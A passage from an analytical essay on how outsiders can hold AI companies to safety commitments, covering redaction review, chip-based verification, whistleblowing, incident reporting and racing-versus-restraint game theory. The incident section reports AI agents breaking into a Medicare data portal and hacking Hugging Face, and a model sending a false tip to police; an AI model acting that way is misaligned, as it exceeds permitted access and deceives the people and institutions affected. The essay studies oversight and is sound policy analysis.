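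A reviewer can also judge a company's redactions. For a review published in March 2026, METR read an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria. A second organisation could recheck a random sample of such decisions, as the engineers did with readings in Gujarat. Dangerous details could go to a government body with security clearance, and purely commercial ones to a reviewer with no ties to competitors. If Anthropic refused to share the evidence, Congress could demand it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

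A company could also release its full report after a year, since details of a training method lose much of their value once competitors have found something better. If it published a digital fingerprint of the report now, a short code that would change if anyone altered a word, readers could later confirm that nobody had edited the report in the meantime. The release would come too late to affect the decision in question, but a company that expected readers to see its evidence eventually would have a reason to describe it fairly.

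Cotra's argument suggests a limit to all these options. Researchers do not yet agree on how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and she thinks they cannot develop standards if they have to rely on someone else's opaque judgement. Outsiders may learn from a confidential review whether to believe a company today, but the review does little to help other researchers learn to measure the risk better.

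### What hardware could verify

Some facts about a company's models leave traces in the chips that train and run them, so inspectors could learn them without taking the company's word. Some chips can already produce a signed statement of what software they are running. An inspector could use this to confirm that the model a company offers to customers is the one that passed its tests.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check a company's training runs. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the company would keep a record of each full run. Inspectors would collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, repeat short stretches of the training, and see whether the results matched. They could detect an undeclared training run without publishing anything about the company's methods.

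Inspectors can detect a large training run by checking a small sample of chips. Suppose a company secretly uses 10% of its chips for training that it has promised to pause. If inspectors examine 50 chips at random, the chance that they miss the run is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If the company uses only 1% of its chips, that chance rises to about 60%, and inspectors would need to check about 300 chips to have a 95% chance of catching the run.

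The calculation assumes that inspectors know where all the chips are and that nobody has tampered with them, so Shavit also wanted authorities to track who owns advanced chips. Hardware checks would be most useful for promises about quantities, such as a pause in training above a certain size. They cannot show whether a model is dangerous. They could show how much computing power a company had given to a project labelled "safety", but somebody would still have to read the research to decide whether the label was fair.

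### What staff can disclose

Employees can report a broken commitment without an invitation from the company, but companies have discouraged them from doing so. OpenAI threatened to take back the shares of departing staff who criticised it, as Piper revealed in Vox in May 2024. Staff also had to keep the exit agreement secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign it, said the shares at stake were about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman said he had not known about the threat and was embarrassed by it. Anthropic had put similar clauses in some severance agreements. McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company was removing them and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

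A secret agreement of this kind also makes silence hard to interpret. Suppose ten people leave a company that has a serious safety problem, and each has a 30% chance of speaking up. All ten would stay silent only about 3% of the time, so outsiders could take silence as reassuring. If the agreement reduces each person's chance to 3%, all ten will stay silent about 74% of the time, and outsiders who don't know about the agreement will be wrongly reassured.

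In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop such agreements and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also wanted protection for staff who went public after other channels had failed, which is more than California's law now gives employees.

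Employees can be wrong, and most see only part of a company's work. An embedded reviewer could help by checking the evidence behind a complaint. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, so an employee with a concern can now take it to someone outside the management chain who can also investigate it. Staff may still hesitate if they think managers will learn who talked.

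### Incidents disclosed late

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a website where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the tip was marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

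Neither incident seems to have done much damage, but both left the people affected unable to respond for months. If the Medicare breach had exposed patients' records, the patients would not have known for about three months. Outsiders judging the companies in July also thought better of them than the facts justified.

A company may be slow to tell others about an incident, and even a perfectly honest one may be slow to notice it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on that report, points out that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the systems that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risk once it had. An outside reviewer who relied on the company's own list of incidents would have missed the gap too. The records that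 Avin and colleagues proposed would help, because a reviewer could search them for problems that nobody inside had looked for.

A reporting deadline that runs from when a company discovers an incident also gives the company a reason not to look hard for incidents. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring companies to publish both the date of each incident and the date they discovered it. Outsiders could then question a company that repeatedly took months to notice what its agents had done, even if it always reported within a day of finding out.

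Companies are reluctant to report safety incidents because each report harms their reputation. Aviation has had a partial solution since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential safety reports from American pilots. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise pilots for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Avin and colleagues suggested a similar system for AI, in which developers would report anonymously to a trusted third party. They thought a company would have little reason to share its incidents unless it trusted its competitors to do the same, and that governments might eventually have to require companies to share them.

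## Whether one company can bind itself while rivals do not

Many precautions put a company at a greater disadvantage when its competitors do not take them. For example, a company that reports every incident can look more dangerous than a rival that hides its own. The three views of reliability disagree most sharply about what a company should do in that situation. People who favour structures want it to bind itself so firmly that it keeps its promises anyway. Karnofsky worries that a company bound this firmly would fall behind and lose its influence, so he wants its leaders to stay free to respond. People who favour law want one rule for every developer, so that no company has to restrain itself alone.

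A good deal turns on how much a company gains by racing while its rivals hold back.

### Two games

Suppose two firms each choose whether to restrain themselves or race, and score the result by everything they care about, including safety. If both restrain, each gets 4. If both race, each gets only 2, because neither has gained on the other and both have built more dangerous models. A firm that restrains alone gets 0. The two games differ only in what a firm gets by racing against a rival that restrains:

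| Firm's choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain (either game) | 4 | 0 |
| Race (Stag Hunt) | 3 | 2 |
| Race (Prisoner's Dilemma) | 5 | 2 |

The Stag Hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. Let p be the chance that the rival restrains. Restraint is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so restraint is at least as good when p is two-thirds or more. Neither firm gains by racing if its rival restrains, so each races only because it fears that the other will. Credible checking can therefore be enough, since an inspector who raises a firm's confidence in its rival's restraint from 50% to 80% changes the firm's best choice from racing to restraint. One firm could also bind itself first, tightly enough that its rival had no doubt it would restrain, and the rival would then prefer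 restraint too.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if a firm thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, the expected value of racing is 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2. The expected value of holding back is 4p, which is lower for every p. A firm that bound itself would get 0, while its rival would race and get 5. Checking whether the rival is restrained does not help by itself, because a firm that knows its rival is restrained still does better by racing.

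Only a penalty for racing changes this. A penalty above 1 brings the 5 below 4, which makes mutual restraint stable because neither firm gains by abandoning it alone. But a firm that expects its rival to race will still race unless the penalty is above 2. If the penalty is between 1 and 2, the firm's choice again depends on how confident it is that its rival will restrain. With a penalty of 1.5, it should restrain if it is at least 50% sure that its rival will. The penalty also has to apply to both firms, or the one that faces it will restrain alone.

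Rivals can sometimes supply the penalty themselves. Suppose the firms play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and each would respond to a betrayal by racing from then on. A firm that breaks the truce then gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, so breaking it is worthwhile only if the chance of each further round is below one-third. Companies that release models every few months should usually expect another round, but a company that thinks its next model will put it permanently ahead may not expect one.

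Having more rivals makes restraint harder. In a Stag Hunt where a single racer can spoil everyone else's restraint, a firm with five independent rivals has to be about 92% sure that each of them will hold back for its own restraint to make sense.

### Which game AI companies are in

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued that companies could change the incentives and expectations that determine whether they cooperate. They listed five things that make a company more willing to cooperate, each corresponding to a number in the example: more confidence that its rival will cooperate (a higher p), a larger gain from mutual restraint (the 4), a smaller loss from restraining alone (the 0), a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival (the 3 or 5), and greater harm to itself when everybody races (the 2). Any change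 that solves a Prisoner's Dilemma would also solve a Stag Hunt, but a change that solves a Stag Hunt may not solve a Prisoner's Dilemma.

They argued that drug companies do not usually race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers make them pay for more of the harm they cause. They also compared the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which had no real sanctions, with an inspection body set up by the nuclear industry, which had an agreement with a federal regulator that could impose sanctions. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful.

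Askell and colleagues admitted that their model was too simple, because companies can be more or less careful, can neglect safety without meaning to, and may be unable to tell whether their rivals are keeping an agreement. They also warned that cooperation gets harder when the leading companies are close together, as those in the US are now.

In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said that too many developers do not want to slow down at all. He therefore rejected the usual view of the race as a coordination problem, in which everyone would like to slow down but nobody dares to go first. Some developers, he said, don't believe in the risks, and a few might accept a 10% chance of destroying the world in return for a 10% chance of building the most successful business ever. He expected these developers to be delighted if Anthropic stopped, because they would have a better chance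 of winning and could hire people who want to work at the frontier. He thought progress would slow only slightly even if everybody who shared his fears left the field. He compared a careful company competing with such rivals to someone fighting off tigers in the wilderness, which nobody would call a betrayal.

His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the coordination picture was truer in 2019, when there were fewer companies and their leaders were more worried. Karnofsky partly agreed, but doubted that a slowdown then would have been large or that anyone would have used the time well. Wiblin also wondered whether leaders were privately more frightened than they let on. Karnofsky said he would be embarrassed if so, and astonished if this were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people building AI in China.

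Suppose Karnofsky is right, and that a rival that dismisses the risks gets 4 when both race and only 2 when both restrain, with the other payoffs as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This rival would gain nothing from an offer to restrain in return. The penalty would have to exceed 3 before it would keep a truce, and 4 before it would restrain itself regardless of what others did. So his argument weakens the case for a company binding itself but strengthens the case for law. He accepts this, and said in the same interview that he saw no way to bring the risk really low unless government policy made everyone comply with the same rules.

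### Promises that depend on rivals

In most safety frameworks, a company's promises depend on the level of danger, but a company can also make a promise that depends on what its rivals do. AI Lab Watch recommends such promises and says the company should also explain how its rivals could assure it that they will act too.

A firm's promise to copy its rival's choice can work even in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the firm is certain to keep the promise, the rival has to choose between a payoff of 4 for mutual restraint and 2 for mutual racing, so it should choose restraint. But the firm can then get 5 instead of 4 by breaking its promise, so it needs to have more than 1 to lose, such as a deposit it would forfeit.

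In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. But OpenAI could avoid this duty by deciding that a rival had the wrong values or was not yet close enough. A usable version would name the rivals, or specify how to identify them, and let someone other than OpenAI decide whether they had met the condition.

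Conditional promises can also deadlock. If five companies each promise to pause once the other four have paused, all five can keep racing forever without breaking their word. They could avoid this by agreeing on a date when every promise takes effect. But if they require everyone to join, a single holdout can block the agreement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has still not come into force, because 44 listed countries must all ratify it first. A promise that takes effect once most of the leading companies have joined is easier to start, though it leaves the rest free to race.

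A company that can't see what its rivals are doing will usually follow its default, which may be to restrain itself unless it has evidence that others are racing, or to race unless it has evidence that others are safe. Anthropic's current policy, which ties some delays to strong evidence about competitors, is closer to the second.

These promises also need to be more stable than promises that depend on how dangerous a company's models are. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) defended if-then commitments as rough first versions that companies should try out and keep revising. Revision makes sense while a company is learning about its own models, but a rival that has given up a lead in return for a promise needs to know that the promise will not change next month.

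### The attempts of 2026

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of AI companies asked the US government for help with coordination in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Dario Amodei, and Willison (2026) later gave the number as 1,324.

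OpenAI supported the effort in a company statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown, so a company could agree without giving anything up yet. Even so, Mowshowitz argues that without this groundwork it would be too late to coordinate well when the need arose.

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, proposing three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what other companies did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He preferred regulation that covered every US frontier company, including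 unwilling ones, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime because laws are slow to pass.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", which fits poorly with Karnofsky's prediction. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they had developed. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry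 Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary commitment to internal controls that Trump had sought. Each promised technical controls, an internal team to test them, an outside evaluator and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. Each company can therefore comply while revealing little to its rivals, and the accord does not limit any company's pace. It might help a little if the companies are in a Stag Hunt, but it contains no penalty that would matter if they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

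Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He asked for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its successors, and general powers to pace the frontier. Hours later, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law.

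These events suggest that companies' incentives differ from one precaution to another. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators the same day, as a firm in a Stag Hunt would. Evaluators are a fairly small burden, though, and Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks neither company has given them the full access an employee has. The companies have been much slower to match one another in delaying models. While Anthropic was preparing to delay its next model, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

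A US law would leave the same problem between countries. Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day waiting period delayed each new US model by the full 90 days, and Chinese developers did not wait, three such delays would use up about nine months of that lead. This is partly why he wants tighter controls on chip exports. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him calling the democracies' lead "breathing room".

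### Regulatory capture and antitrust

David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, quotes Sacks's argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also predicted that the rules would strangle new companies.

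The charge of self-interest fits some of the proposals better than others. An audit that cost $20 million would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one earning $100 million. Congress could exempt smaller developers, much as California reserves its strictest duties for companies with large revenues. A waiting period that covers only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day rule does, is harder to explain as self-interest because it would mainly delay the leading companies. Established companies could still influence the details, but Amodei's motives are not a reason to reject a rule that would work.

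Antitrust law is a more immediate difficulty. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

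US law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, but it lets them reach the same decision independently. Public statements of support may therefore be weak evidence of an agreement. A well-designed promise to slow down if rivals do is riskier, because its inspections and penalty for cheating make it look a lot like a cartel agreement. Askell and colleagues argued that companies could cooperate on safety and still compete on research. That defence works well for shared testing standards but less well for an agreed limit on the pace of research.

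Companies that agree with each other to slow down could violate antitrust law. By November, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) was advising companies on this risk. A statute would avoid most of it, because companies that slow down to comply with the law have not made an agreement with each other.

### Whether reliability pays

Some sceptics think competition eventually erodes every private pledge, even when a company's leaders mean well. A pledge is easy to keep until it stops a company from doing something valuable. A company that still keeps it then has less money and computing power for its next model, so in time most companies at the frontier will be ones that gave up their pledges. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause, and the weaker promises its main rivals now make, fit this prediction. Amodei does not dispute the whole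 argument. Mowshowitz quotes him writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

Amodei replies that being responsible also brings rewards. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some good practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail", and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a race to the top, and it resembles the high-trust market that a LessWrong commenter hoped for.

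In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a reward for restraint has the same effect as a penalty for racing. If better staff and loyal customers added more than 1 to a careful firm's payoff, mutual restraint would be stable. If they added more than 2, restraint would be the best choice whatever the rival did. But some of this advantage comes from being more careful than competitors, so it shrinks as they catch up. If the whole advantage disappeared once both firms were careful, each would again be tempted to race.

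The evidence for these rewards comes mostly from Amodei, who has an obvious interest in the theory. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting effect but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about how much recruits care. He also objects that Anthropic draws others into a race towards superintelligence while encouraging them to be responsible. Amodei admits to part of this tension. His strategy works best for the leading company, but being ahead speeds up the whole field.

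The rewards of reliability probably depend on what the company gives up. Karnofsky expects responsible companies to attract recruits, but he also expects a company that slowed down to lose them to rivals still trying to win. Both could be true, since a researcher might choose the more careful of two leading companies and still leave if it stopped building leading models. The rewards may therefore outweigh the burden of testing, evaluators and perhaps a six-week delay, but a company that paused for two years could lose the people its promise to pause had attracted.
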